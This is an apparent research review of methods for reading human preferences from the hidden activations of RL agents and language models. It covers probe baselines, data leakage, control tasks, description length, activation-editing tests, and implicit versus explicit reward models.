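In the landmark game that Matiisen and colleagues studied, each agent's observation is 14 numbers, which give its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. After training the agents, they recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they trained a linear probe on 3,000 of the episodes to predict where each agent would end up, and tested it on the other 1,000. Each probe therefore had plenty of labelled examples for so few inputs.

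After shuffling broke the agents' habit of going to favourite landmarks, a probe on the first hidden layer predicted another agent's target 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the observations and on the second hidden layer did worse, and probes on the network's outputs did no better than chance. The first-layer probe beat chance even at the first step, before any agent had moved, and improved as the episode went on.

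A linear probe struggles with the observations here, as a small example shows. Suppose another agent stands at position 0 on a line and heads for the nearer of two landmarks. It goes to landmark 1 when landmarks 1 and 2 are at +1 and +2, or at −1 and −2. If we swap the landmarks in both cases, it goes to landmark 2. A linear probe adds up the positions with fixed weights, so the positive and negative positions cancel within each pair of cases, and the average score is the same whether the answer is landmark 1 or landmark 2. A hidden layer can compute the distances, which make the answer easy to read.

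A probe with its own hidden layer might therefore do as well from the 14 numbers as from the agent's activations, but Matiisen and colleagues used only linear probes. In their introduction, they write that the target can't be linearly decoded from the observations. In their results section, they claim only that accuracy is numerically better from the first hidden layer than from the observations, and this weaker claim is safer to rely on.

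Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the drop from the first hidden layer to the second occurs because the second layer mainly represents the agent's own next action and loses some information about the others. Wichers read the last hidden layer and still found a strong signal, perhaps because the next action in his environment depends directly on the human's state. Where that dependence is weaker, an engineer who reads only the last layer could miss a preference that an earlier layer contains.

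Bush and colleagues found a similar advantage for linear probes in Sokoban, with better statistics. They trained each probe from five random starting points and reported the variation, which was small compared with the gap between probes of the agent's memory and probes of the observation. But they were decoding the agent's own plans, which an agent has more reason to compute than anything about another character.

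Chung and colleagues come closest to testing whether the advantage persists with a strong reader and plenty of labels. Their predictors were large networks that always received the current state and action, so the experiment measured how much the agent's internal states added. They trained on six amounts of data, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, with three predictors in each condition. Even so, the hidden states of DRC and IMPALA helped to predict the agent's actions, though not its visits to the blue square, which had no effect on its reward. This matches Wichers's table, where activations helped only if the human mattered to the agent. Chung and colleagues' smallest training set is still 20 times the size of Wichers's, so their experiment doesn't show what happens with 50 labels.

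### A third competitor: learning from observations without labels

So far the baseline has had to learn everything about the images from its 50 labels. In practice, an engineer has a huge number of unlabelled observations by the time the agent finishes training, and she would train a network on those before using any labels. Wichers's autoencoder was an attempt at this, and it failed badly. But an autoencoder processes one image at a time and gives every pixel equal weight, so in the apple world it mostly learns colours and positions and never learns what tends to happen next.

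In 2023, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tried a more promising method, which they call REED. It works as follows:

1. As the agent trains, the software stores every transition it experiences, which consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, and a second, very simple network uses that list to predict a similar description of the next state. Because the second network is so simple, the first one has to do most of the work of capturing how the world changes.
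3. A linear layer on top of the first network learns to predict preferences from comparisons between clips, using the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the layers underneath too.
4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, collects new transitions, and the process repeats.

Metcalf and colleagues tested two versions of the second step. The "distillation" version rewards the network for a prediction close to the actual next state. The "contrastive" version rewards it for a prediction closer to the actual next state than to other states. They added REED to PEBBLE, an existing method for learning from comparisons, and compared the resulting agent with one trained directly on the true reward, reporting the first agent's true reward as a fraction of the second's.

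| Simulated robot | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | With distillation REED, 50 labels | With contrastive REED, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Running cheetah | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Metcalf and colleagues summarise this by saying that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. For the four-legged walker, the better version of REED does slightly better than that. For the other two robots it falls somewhat short. The results varied a lot between the ten runs, with standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.28, so none of these gaps is clearly more than noise. The improvement over PEBBLE with 50 labels is much clearer for the two-legged walker and the cheetah. (The abstract gives 83% for the four-legged walker with 50 labels, but the results table has 65%.)

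They also checked whether any extra task without labels would have helped, by replacing next-state prediction with a task based on altered copies of the same image. With 1,000 labels, this task roughly quadrupled PEBBLE's score on the two-legged walker, but with 50 labels it raised the score only from 5.5% to 5.6%. REED beat PEBBLE, with or without this task, at every number of labels. When labels are scarce, what the network learns from the unlabelled data seems to matter a great deal, and learning how the world changes is more useful than learning what images look like. This may be why Wichers's autoencoder did so badly.

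The distillation version of REED can "collapse", meaning the network represents every state in the same way, so its predictions are always right but useless. This happened on both robot-arm tasks in the main results table, where successive observations look much alike. The contrastive version avoided collapse but still needed thousands of labels on those tasks.

We can't compare REED's figures directly with Wichers's AUCs, because Metcalf and colleagues measured how well an agent performs after training on the predicted reward. Each of their 50 labels also compares two clips of 50 steps, which may give more information than a yes or no about a single moment. The labels come from a program that knows the true reward, and the agent is alone in the scene.

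Still, their method would apply to the apple world. To predict the next state, a network has to predict when the human will start taking apples, so representing the human's patience would be useful even without a reward. The network might even do better than the agent in some cases. The unpenalized agent did not need to predict the human's reactions, but a network trained to predict the next state would, because those reactions affect the next state.

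The agent's activations may also have an advantage. A network that predicts everything must also describe the many details of a rich environment that have nothing to do with the human. The agent's reward trains its network to focus on the few details that affect its plans. If the human's mood is one of those, it may stand out more clearly in the agent's activations than in a general description of the world. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the environment, and neither Wichers nor the follow-up team tested a predictor of this kind.

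### No replication since 2021

Neither project seems to have been replicated between 2024 and 2026, and no study seems to compare all three sources on a human preference. The most similar recent work, *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026), replaces the trained agent with a language model that observes other agents in bargaining and negotiation games. A classifier uses the model's hidden states to predict another agent's decisions.

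Hidden states alone gave an AUC of 0.70 for bargaining and 0.54 for negotiation, where 0.5 is chance. When the classifier also received a description of the state of the game, the AUCs rose to 0.79 and 0.84. The standard errors were 0.013 or less. The model's output scores were far less useful than its hidden states and added nothing to them, much as Q-values were less useful than activations in the apple world. But this model only observes the players and gets no reward for understanding them, so the study doesn't test whether an agent learns about people because it has to deal with them. The results do suggest that a predictor given both activations and observations may be better than one given either alone, a combination that Wichers's design leaves out.

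An experimenter could run the missing comparison in the apple world with few resources. She could train separate predictors on the images, the agent's activations, the images and those activations together, the activations of an unpenalized agent, the activations of an untrained network, and a REED-style description learned from the agent's recordings. She could give each predictor 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 labels, tune them all with equal effort, and repeat everything with at least ten separately trained agents. If the REED-style description did as well as the agent's activations throughout, recordings of the human's reactions would be enough, and the agent's own reward would have added nothing.

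## Checking that the predictor reads a preference and not an artefact

A predictor can reach a high AUC without having learned the preference, by relying on a flaw in the test or on something that merely accompanies the preference. For example, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a study of language models, corrects two earlier versions of the same paper and lowers the headline accuracy from 95.2% to 64.7%. It is a single-author preprint on one model family and one dataset, so the corrected figure may not hold elsewhere, but other researchers could easily make the same mistakes.

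Kirin tested whether a small predictor could identify, from a frozen language model's hidden states, which of two replies a person had preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token (a word or piece of a word). The data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two final replies.

### A habit of choosing the first reply

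The predictor with 95.2% accuracy takes two replies and returns a positive score if it favours the first. The replies came in random order during training, but in the test the preferred reply always came first, and Kirin counted every positive score as correct. A rerun of this test gave 94.9% accuracy, which fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second.

To see what happened, we can split the scores for each pair into two parts. If *c* is the reply the person chose and *r* the one she rejected, then

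$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(c,r) - s(r,c)\right], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(c,r) + s(r,c)\right]$$

The order part averaged +1.26. Suppose the content part for some pair is −0.4, which slightly favours the rejected reply. With the preferred reply first, the score is 1.26 − 0.4 = 0.86, and the test counts a wrong judgement as correct. With the rejected reply first, the score is 1.26 + 0.4 = 1.66. The reader favours the first reply in both orders, as it did in 75.8% of all pairs. Scoring both orders and keeping only the content part gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

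Kirin's original check for order effects couldn't detect the bias. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after the swap. This seemed reassuring, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

The accuracy curve was another warning sign. Test accuracy rose from 83.3% after one pass through the training data to 95.2% after two, then fell to 62.4% after five, while training accuracy rose steadily. The first version of the paper attributed the peak to a well-timed learning-rate schedule. But when both orders are scored, accuracy goes from 63.7% to 65.3% with no peak, which shows that only the bias had risen and fallen.

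An engineer who compares pairs of clips from the orchard should score each pair in both orders, to check whether the predictor favours a clip because of its position in the pair. A predictor that scores each clip separately and subtracts one score from the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model, can't have this bias.

### Test examples that the predictor has already seen

The first version also reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe. Each pair supplied two rows of data: the difference between the two replies' hidden states, labelled 1, and the same difference with its sign reversed, labelled 0. Kirin then split the rows at random, so the test set contained mirror images of training rows. The probe had no constant term, so if it scored a row at +3, it scored the mirror image at −3. If it classified a training row correctly through memorisation, it therefore also classified the mirror image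 correctly. With both rows of each pair on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

Leakage can also push a score below chance. A second linear probe labelled single replies as chosen or rejected, but for 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training set. The two replies have opposite labels, so a probe that relied on features of the conversation tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, which was wrong. Its accuracy was 21.75%, compared with 54.9% when both replies were kept in the same set.

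The first version had used the 21.75% as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies and not as a property of each. Linear probes couldn't have distinguished these possibilities anyway, because a linear score for the difference between two replies equals one reply's score minus the other's. Kirin later compared two small nonlinear networks. The one that read both replies together was right 65.6% of the time, and the one that scored them separately was right 64.9% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so the question remains open.

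Neighbouring moments in a recording of an agent are nearly identical. If the person stays angry for ten steps, and some of those steps are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can recognise the episode instead of the anger. The engineer should therefore keep each episode within one set, and all of a person's episodes within one set if she wants to make claims about new people. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, took a similar precaution with a language model that moved through a small grid. They had 3,194 decisions but only 142 possible states, so they kept all occurrences of a state in the same set.

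Wichers doesn't mention keeping episodes together. With only 50 training moments from a large random sample, near-copies may have been rare, but only a count could confirm this.

### Inputs that lack the answer

Some artefacts make a predictor look worse than it is. In the second version of Kirin's paper, the software kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation. The two texts in a pair differ only in the final reply, so in long conversations this removed the only difference between them. After this truncation, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs were identical, including 34 that had been identical from the start. The probe gave these pairs a score of exactly zero, which the scoring rule counted as wrong.

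The reported accuracy of 56.5% corresponds to 4,520 correct pairs, which is 61.5% of the 7,351 pairs that still differed. The remedy is to keep the end of the conversation, count identical inputs and give half credit for ties.

A similar mistake in an agent experiment could make the activations look better than they are if the agent has memory but the observation baseline sees only single images. Two identical images can then have opposite labels, and no predictor that sees only the images can get both right. The engineer can detect the problem by counting identical inputs with different labels.

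After all three corrections, the linear probe still beat simple rules. Always choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, and a model that used the length of the replies and the overall size of their activations was right 52.9% of the time. The hidden states seem to contain some information about the preference, though these predictors could not extract much.

### Untrained networks and random labels

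Even with a clean split, some of a probe's success may have nothing to do with what the network learned. Probing an untrained network of the same shape helps check for this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, the language model from the earlier discussion of conditional probing. The probes scored 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers, and 96.3% on an untrained network that processed the same word embeddings. Word identity alone is therefore enough to achieve most of the probes' accuracy.

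In the apple world, the engineer would feed the recorded observations to an untrained copy of the agent's network and probe the copy's internal representations. She shouldn't let the untrained copy choose actions, because it would then encounter different observations, making the comparison with the trained network unfair.

A control task measures how much the probe can do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. Because the labels are random, knowledge of grammar doesn't help, and the probe has to memorise each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

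| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe did almost as well with meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer barely reduced that accuracy and greatly widened the gap between its accuracy on real and meaningless labels. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off units during training, didn't reliably help.

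A random label has to be attached to something that recurs. If every moment in the orchard gets its own random label, there is nothing to memorise, and every probe will score about 0.5 on new moments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would suit the orchard well. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in a language model's reasoning, because a probe could have predicted whether the model would succeed from position alone. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

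The orchard engineer could shuffle the satisfaction labels among moments with the same number of apples. If 80% of the moments with eight apples were labelled satisfied before the shuffle, 80% still are afterwards, but which ones is random. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only what the apple count predicts. If it scores 0.91 and the real probe scores 0.93, the apple count explains nearly all of the real probe's score.

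Selectivity is less useful for comparing different inputs, such as activations and images. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a random model, so they depend on the input as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the control task is unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but the task gives it a single label, which rewards pure memorisation.

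### Counting the effort

Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. It can reveal memorisation that accuracy does not. One way to calculate it is to send the labels in blocks. The sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and each new label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label.

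Suppose the engineer has 50 labels. The first ten take one bit each to encode. If the probe then gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the next ten take 3.2 bits altogether. If that probability rises to 0.9 after 20 labels, the last 30 take 4.6 bits, which brings the total to about 18. If the probe couldn't predict the labels, the total would be about 50 bits.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* applied description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels using the probe, to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, a large probe was more accurate with random labels (96.3%) than with real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another set of experiments on parts of speech, accuracy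 was 97.8% for a trained layer and 95.7% for an untrained one, while the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained layer and 294,000 with the untrained one.

### Fair scores and fair baselines

Unbalanced labels can make a useless predictor look good. If the person is satisfied in 475 of 500 moments, a predictor that always answers "satisfied" is 95% accurate. Bush and colleagues had unbalanced labels in Sokoban, where the agent never steps onto most squares again, and Matiisen and colleagues had a related problem with favourite landmarks. Bush and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight. The predictor that always answers "satisfied" gets 0.97 for satisfied moments and 0 for unsatisfied ones, for an average of 0.49. AUC also reveals that this predictor is useless, since a constant score gives an AUC of 0.5.

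The observation baseline needs the same labels as the activations, the same number of settings to try and, if the agent has memory, the same history. The engineer should also try the simplest predictors she can think of, such as the apple count or the number of steps left in the episode. Okcu and colleagues could predict from activations how strongly their language model favoured one action over the others, with a correlation of 0.77, but a baseline that used only length reached 0.64.

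### Preference, reward, action or apple count?

A probe that passes all these checks reads something real in the activations, but that something may not be the preference. Just before the person in the apple world gets angry, the apple count is high, the agent can expect to lose reward, and the agent may be heading for the fence. A probe could predict her mood from any of these. Comparing the agent with Wichers's control agent doesn't show which one the probe uses, because removing the penalty makes all of them less important to the agent.

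To separate mood from apple count, we can use two simulated humans, Ann and Ben, in otherwise identical scenes. Ann tolerates five apples and Ben tolerates ten.

| Apples taken | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 7 | unsatisfied | satisfied |
| 12 | unsatisfied | unsatisfied |

Suppose a probe reads only the apple count, and all six cases are equally common. There are nine ways to pair a satisfied case with an unsatisfied one. The probe orders eight of them correctly and ties on Ann and Ben at seven apples, for an AUC of 0.94. This is slightly higher than Wichers's headline result, even though the probe has no information about anyone's mood. If we use only the scenes with seven apples, its AUC falls to 0.5.

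A probe that detects only the human's identity would get those scenes right by always predicting that Ben is satisfied. We can catch this by comparing different moments for the same human. Identity is then constant, so this probe would score 0.5, which is chance.

The agent must have trained with both kinds of people, and it needs some way to tell Ann from Ben. Letting it find out from experience is better than giving them different colours, because a probe could learn the colours too. Earlier in the episode, Ann takes back a sixth apple and Ben doesn't, and then the scene returns to the same state. This requires an agent with memory and an observation baseline that is given the same history.

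Similar comparisons can rule out the agent's expected reward and its next action.

| Moments to compare | What stays the same | The AUC falls to 0.5 if the probe reads only |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben, both at seven apples | the visible scene | the apple count |
| One human at different apple counts | the human | who the human is |
| Moments with the same highest Q-value | the agent's expected reward | expected reward |
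| Moments before the same action | the agent's next action | the next action |

If anger always lowers expected reward, there may be no moments that fit the third row. The engineer can create some by changing how much anger lowers the reward. With one step left in the episode, an angry human has almost no time to take apples, so her mood hardly affects the agent's reward. A probe that reads her mood should still distinguish anger from calm, while one that reads expected losses won't.

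Wichers placed the buttons at random, which helps with the fourth row because the way to the fence is sometimes left and sometimes right. The published results also suggest that the next action is probably not the whole explanation. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a network that reads all three Q-values can work out the next action, but that network reached an AUC of only 0.79, compared with 0.93 from the activations. However, Wichers didn't run any of the matched comparisons in the table.

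### Erasing what the probe reads

Even if a probe reads the preference, the agent may not use that information. To find out, the engineer has to change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as she predicted.

The simplest change is to erase what a linear probe reads. If *w* is the list of the probe's weights and *h* the activations, the edited activations are

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

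For example, with activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 1 and −0.5, the edited activations are 0.8 and 1.6. After the edit, the weighted sum is zero at every moment, so this probe can no longer distinguish a satisfied person from an angry one. A new probe might still find the information elsewhere, as happened in Jiang's experiments, so the engineer has to fit one to check. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) lists several methods that remove linearly readable information more thoroughly, including INLP and LEACE.

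If the agent relies on the erased information, it should switch the fence on at the wrong times. But it might also do that if the edit damaged its network more generally. She should erase a random direction of the same size for comparison, and check that the agent can still find the buttons and collect apples.

### Changing what the probe reads

Replacing one value with another allows a more specific prediction. The Sokoban experiments by Bush and colleagues are a good model because they tested whether steering the agent with a probe's weights could make it abandon its usual route for a longer one. They used 200 levels for walking and another 200 for pushing a box, and counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

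The edits worked best in the agent's third layer, where the agent took the longer route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. This control is necessary because random edits sometimes also pushed the agent onto the longer route, presumably by disrupting the short one. The random results had a standard deviation of 38 points across five sets of directions, so a single random direction would have been a poor control.

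Bush and colleagues also looked at when the plans appeared during training, saving a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans a probe could read more accurately tended to solve more extra levels when given time to think before moving. An engineer could similarly check whether an apple-world agent starts to time the fence well at the point in training when the human's mood becomes readable.

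The equivalent intervention for a human preference would use matched scenes and predictions made in advance:

| Scene | Edit | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Human calm, fence off | add the "unsatisfied" direction | the agent goes to turn on the fence |
| Human about to get angry, fence off | add the "satisfied" direction | the agent leaves the fence off and loses apples |
| Human calm, fence already on | add the "unsatisfied" direction | no change |

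The last hidden layer, which Wichers probed, is a bad place for this test. In a typical deep Q-network, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the activations in that layer, so adding a fixed direction to them changes the Q-values by the same amounts in every scene. It might make "left" more attractive, but would do so whether the fence button was on the left or the right. After an edit to an earlier layer, the rest of the network can still combine the human's apparent mood with the position of the button. If the agent then goes left when the button is on the left and right when it is on the right, the edit has changed more than a preference for one action.

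When the human is simulated, an even better test is to compare editing the agent's activations with changing the human's preference itself. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this with a network that watches simulated agents and infers their preferences. It edits an inferred preference, records which goal the network then predicts, and checks which goal the simulated agent pursues when given the same edited preference. For the apple world, the engineer would lower the human's tolerance from ten apples to five and let the agent learn this from experience. She would then return to the original human, edit the agent's activations instead, and check whether the agent behaved in the same way.

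In some related experiments, changing an agent's estimate of another agent did affect its behaviour. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents to estimate named quantities, such as another agent's strategy, and to choose actions using those estimates. Overriding an estimate changed their behaviour in ways that fitted its meaning. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that a team did worse whenever the experimenters overrode one player's estimate of which way any player was facing. Only two of a teammate's estimates had this effect when overridden, and one of those was about the teammate itself. But the designers trained these agents to make such estimates, so the experiments don't show that an agent would use a human preference it had learned to represent without being trained to.

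### What a failed edit means

When an edit has no effect, the agent may still be using the information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model agent in a grid world. The agent's position and goal could be read from its activations. The researchers replaced the activations in one layer at a time with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's chosen action didn't change in any of 456 attempts. They suggest that the information is spread across layers, so that changing one layer isn't enough.

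Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. They warn that this doesn't show the model ignores the information. They could read how decided the model was well, but their edit aimed to change which action it chose. Replacing all of a layer's activations for the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning worked better, redirecting 20.8% of cases at the best layer. If an edit to the apple-world agent fails, the engineer should therefore try larger edits and several layers before concluding that the agent doesn't use the human's preference.

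## Human preferences in the hidden states of language models

The agent in the apple world had to learn about the human because the human's reactions made it lose apples, whereas a language model learns about people from what they write. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and in much of that text people say what they like, what annoys them and what they regret. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this stage as imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce the human behaviour recorded in the text.

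Tracking what a writer wants still helps the language model predict what she writes next. In this respect it resembles the network of Metcalf and colleagues, which learned to predict the next state of a simulated robot. But nothing the language model does during pretraining changes how anyone behaves, so it has no decision comparable to timing the fence.

Developers then train most chat models further on human comparisons between replies. They can use the comparisons to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning, as Christiano and colleagues did (RLHF), or directly raise the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Human preferences found in a chat model's hidden states may therefore only be what its developers taught it. A base model, which has only gone through pretraining, is a better test of whether a network learns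 human preferences while training for something else. But even a base model's training text includes millions of people stating their preferences outright, whereas the apple-world agent had no such data.

The observation baseline also changes, because the observation is now the text. The probe is compared with a separate model given the same text. Models that interpret text well are nearly always pretrained language models, so this easily becomes a comparison between two language models' hidden states. A model that uses only individual words is a weaker baseline but avoids this problem, so it makes sense to run both.

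### Ranking situations by how pleasant they are

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models represent human wellbeing without being trained to judge it. It uses the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS dataset, which contains about 23,000 pairs of short first-person scenarios. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person in the US. One pair describes eating a sour apple and eating a sour capsule of laundry detergent.

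Freire and colleagues took a model's last-layer activations for each scenario and reduced them with principal component analysis. The simplest version keeps only the main direction, which gives a single number per scenario. In this version, the labels are used only to choose which end of the direction counts as pleasant and where to put the cut-off.

With text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, this single direction picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of pairs. BERT-large, an older language model, had scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set of about 14,000 pairs. With about 5,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

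This method could work with few labels, because it finds the direction from unlabelled text and needs labels only to choose which end is pleasant. Freire and colleagues used the full training set for that choice, but if the direction is right for 74% of pairs, a majority vote over 50 labelled pairs would choose the wrong end less than one time in a thousand.

The dataset helps, though, because its pairs were built to differ in pleasantness, which makes pleasantness a good candidate for the direction of greatest variation. In a mixed collection of conversations, the main direction might reflect the topic or the language instead. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that building the pairs this way is a form of supervision. They also compared two different models, so the near-tie doesn't show that reading a direction is as good as fine-tuning the same network.

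Keeping more components improved the results. With 10 to 50 components, a linear predictor often matched the best results of its kind, and with 300, the best accuracy was 81.84%. Rodionov and colleagues had reached 88% by asking GPT-4 directly, so asking a strong model can work better than probing a weaker one.

Freire and colleagues also tested models of different sizes from four families. With 300 components, accuracy never fell as models in a family got larger, but with one component it sometimes did, notably for the DeBERTa models. Results with few components also depended more on the wording of the prompt, so Freire and colleagues put more trust in the 300-component trend. A larger model may still represent pleasantness well even if its main direction represents something else.

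A high score here means a model can predict what most people would find pleasant. The orchard owner may have unusual tastes, and learning those from her behaviour is a different task.

### What preference training leaves behind

A model trained on human feedback should contain some trace of it. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how well that trace matches the feedback. In their main experiment, they trained three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), so the true feedback for each word was known.

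They chose the five layers whose weights had changed most during this training and used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. To train a probe, they wrote each sentence in three versions that differed by one word, such as "That movie was great", with "okay" or "awful" in place of "great". The probe was trained to predict the distance between the activations for the positive or negative word and those for the neutral word, with a minus sign for negative words. They then compared the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings.

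| Model | Kendall's tau | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Even in the best result, 0.093, the probe ordered only about 55% of pairs correctly, and the other two results are indistinguishable from chance. For example, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, but its true rating was 2.7.

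Marks and colleagues suggest that exact ratings are too fine-grained for the models to have learned or for the probe to recover. They found that the probe did better on words the model produced more often, which fits this explanation. But the columns of the table seem inconsistent. If half the words were positive and half negative, a probe that got the signs right as often as Pythia-160m's did would have a tau of about 0.25 or more, unless it also tended to rank the words within each half in reverse. The columns probably cover different words. The probe's target is also questionable, because the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" can reflect any difference between the words, not just their difference in reward.

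In a second experiment, probes distinguished positive from negative feedback with at least 99.8% accuracy. The models had trained with DPO, some on HH-RLHF (the dataset Kirin used) and others on a dataset that rewards toxic replies. A language model graded the texts for toxicity, danger and bias, and the probes had to separate positive rewrites from negative ones, not predict which of two replies a person had chosen. The wording alone may be enough to separate the rewrites, so the high accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The main results don't compare these probes with a classifier that sees only the text or with probes on the same models before preference training, so they don't show what that training added.

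A further test gives better evidence of whether the models use these features. GPT-4 picked out the features that seemed relevant to writing positive reviews, and Marks and colleagues set them to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, and stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. The models therefore relied on these features for at most a modest part of their performance.

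### How much the text gives away

Real human choices are much harder to predict. Kirin's corrected results on HH-RLHF were 61–65% from hidden states. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the same dataset to score replies, adjusting only a small number of added weights. From the text alone, the models reached AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74 and ranked 60–72% of pairs correctly.

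Oprea and Bâra then gave the models four extra numbers about each reply: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. The best model improved with these additions.

| Input | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 | 77% |
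| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

The four numbers come from text the model already had, so they mostly make the information in that text easier to use, as an agent's activations might. The toxicity score may also add knowledge from outside the dataset, if it comes from a classifier trained on other human judgements. The gain from length is surprisingly large, given that always choosing the longer reply did little better than chance in Kirin's tests. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to interactions between the features and the text.

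These figures provide no evidence that a chat model's hidden states contain more usable information about preferences than a separate reader can find in the text, but they don't rule it out. Kirin kept the language model frozen, while Oprea and Bâra adjusted theirs, and several of their ten models were reward models already trained on preferences. A fair test would use the same pairs and the same number of labels for both, and the hidden states would have to predict preferences better than the text combined with the four simple features.

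### Hidden states or output probabilities

In Wichers's experiment, the last hidden layer was a better source of information about human preferences than the Q-values. A language model's next-token probabilities can also serve as a measure of preference. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) closely compares these probabilities with the model's hidden states as sources.

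An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden state *h* that the network computes after reading a prompt *x* and a reply *y*. An implicit reward model uses how much more likely the reply has become than it was under a reference model, usually the same network before training:

$$r_{\text{explicit}} = u \cdot h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

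Here *u* is a list of learned weights and β is a fixed scale. Both kinds of reward model can start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, but the implicit kind, which DPO trains, usually ranks new replies less accurately.

For example, suppose a model can answer a question in four ways, and people prefer "yes" to "no". Suppose also that training doubles the weight of "yes" and halves the weight of "no" before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%.

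| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 66.7% | 0.51 |
| No | 40% | 16.7% | −0.88 |
| Sure | 10% | 8.3% | −0.18 |
| Nope | 10% | 8.3% | −0.18 |

The model now ranks "yes" above "no", but "sure" and "nope" tie. As "yes" became more likely, their probabilities fell by the same factor, regardless of their meaning. Razin and colleagues prove that when replies are a single token long and the hidden states stay fixed, an implicit reward model always scores exactly 50% on pairs of replies made of tokens it hasn't trained on.

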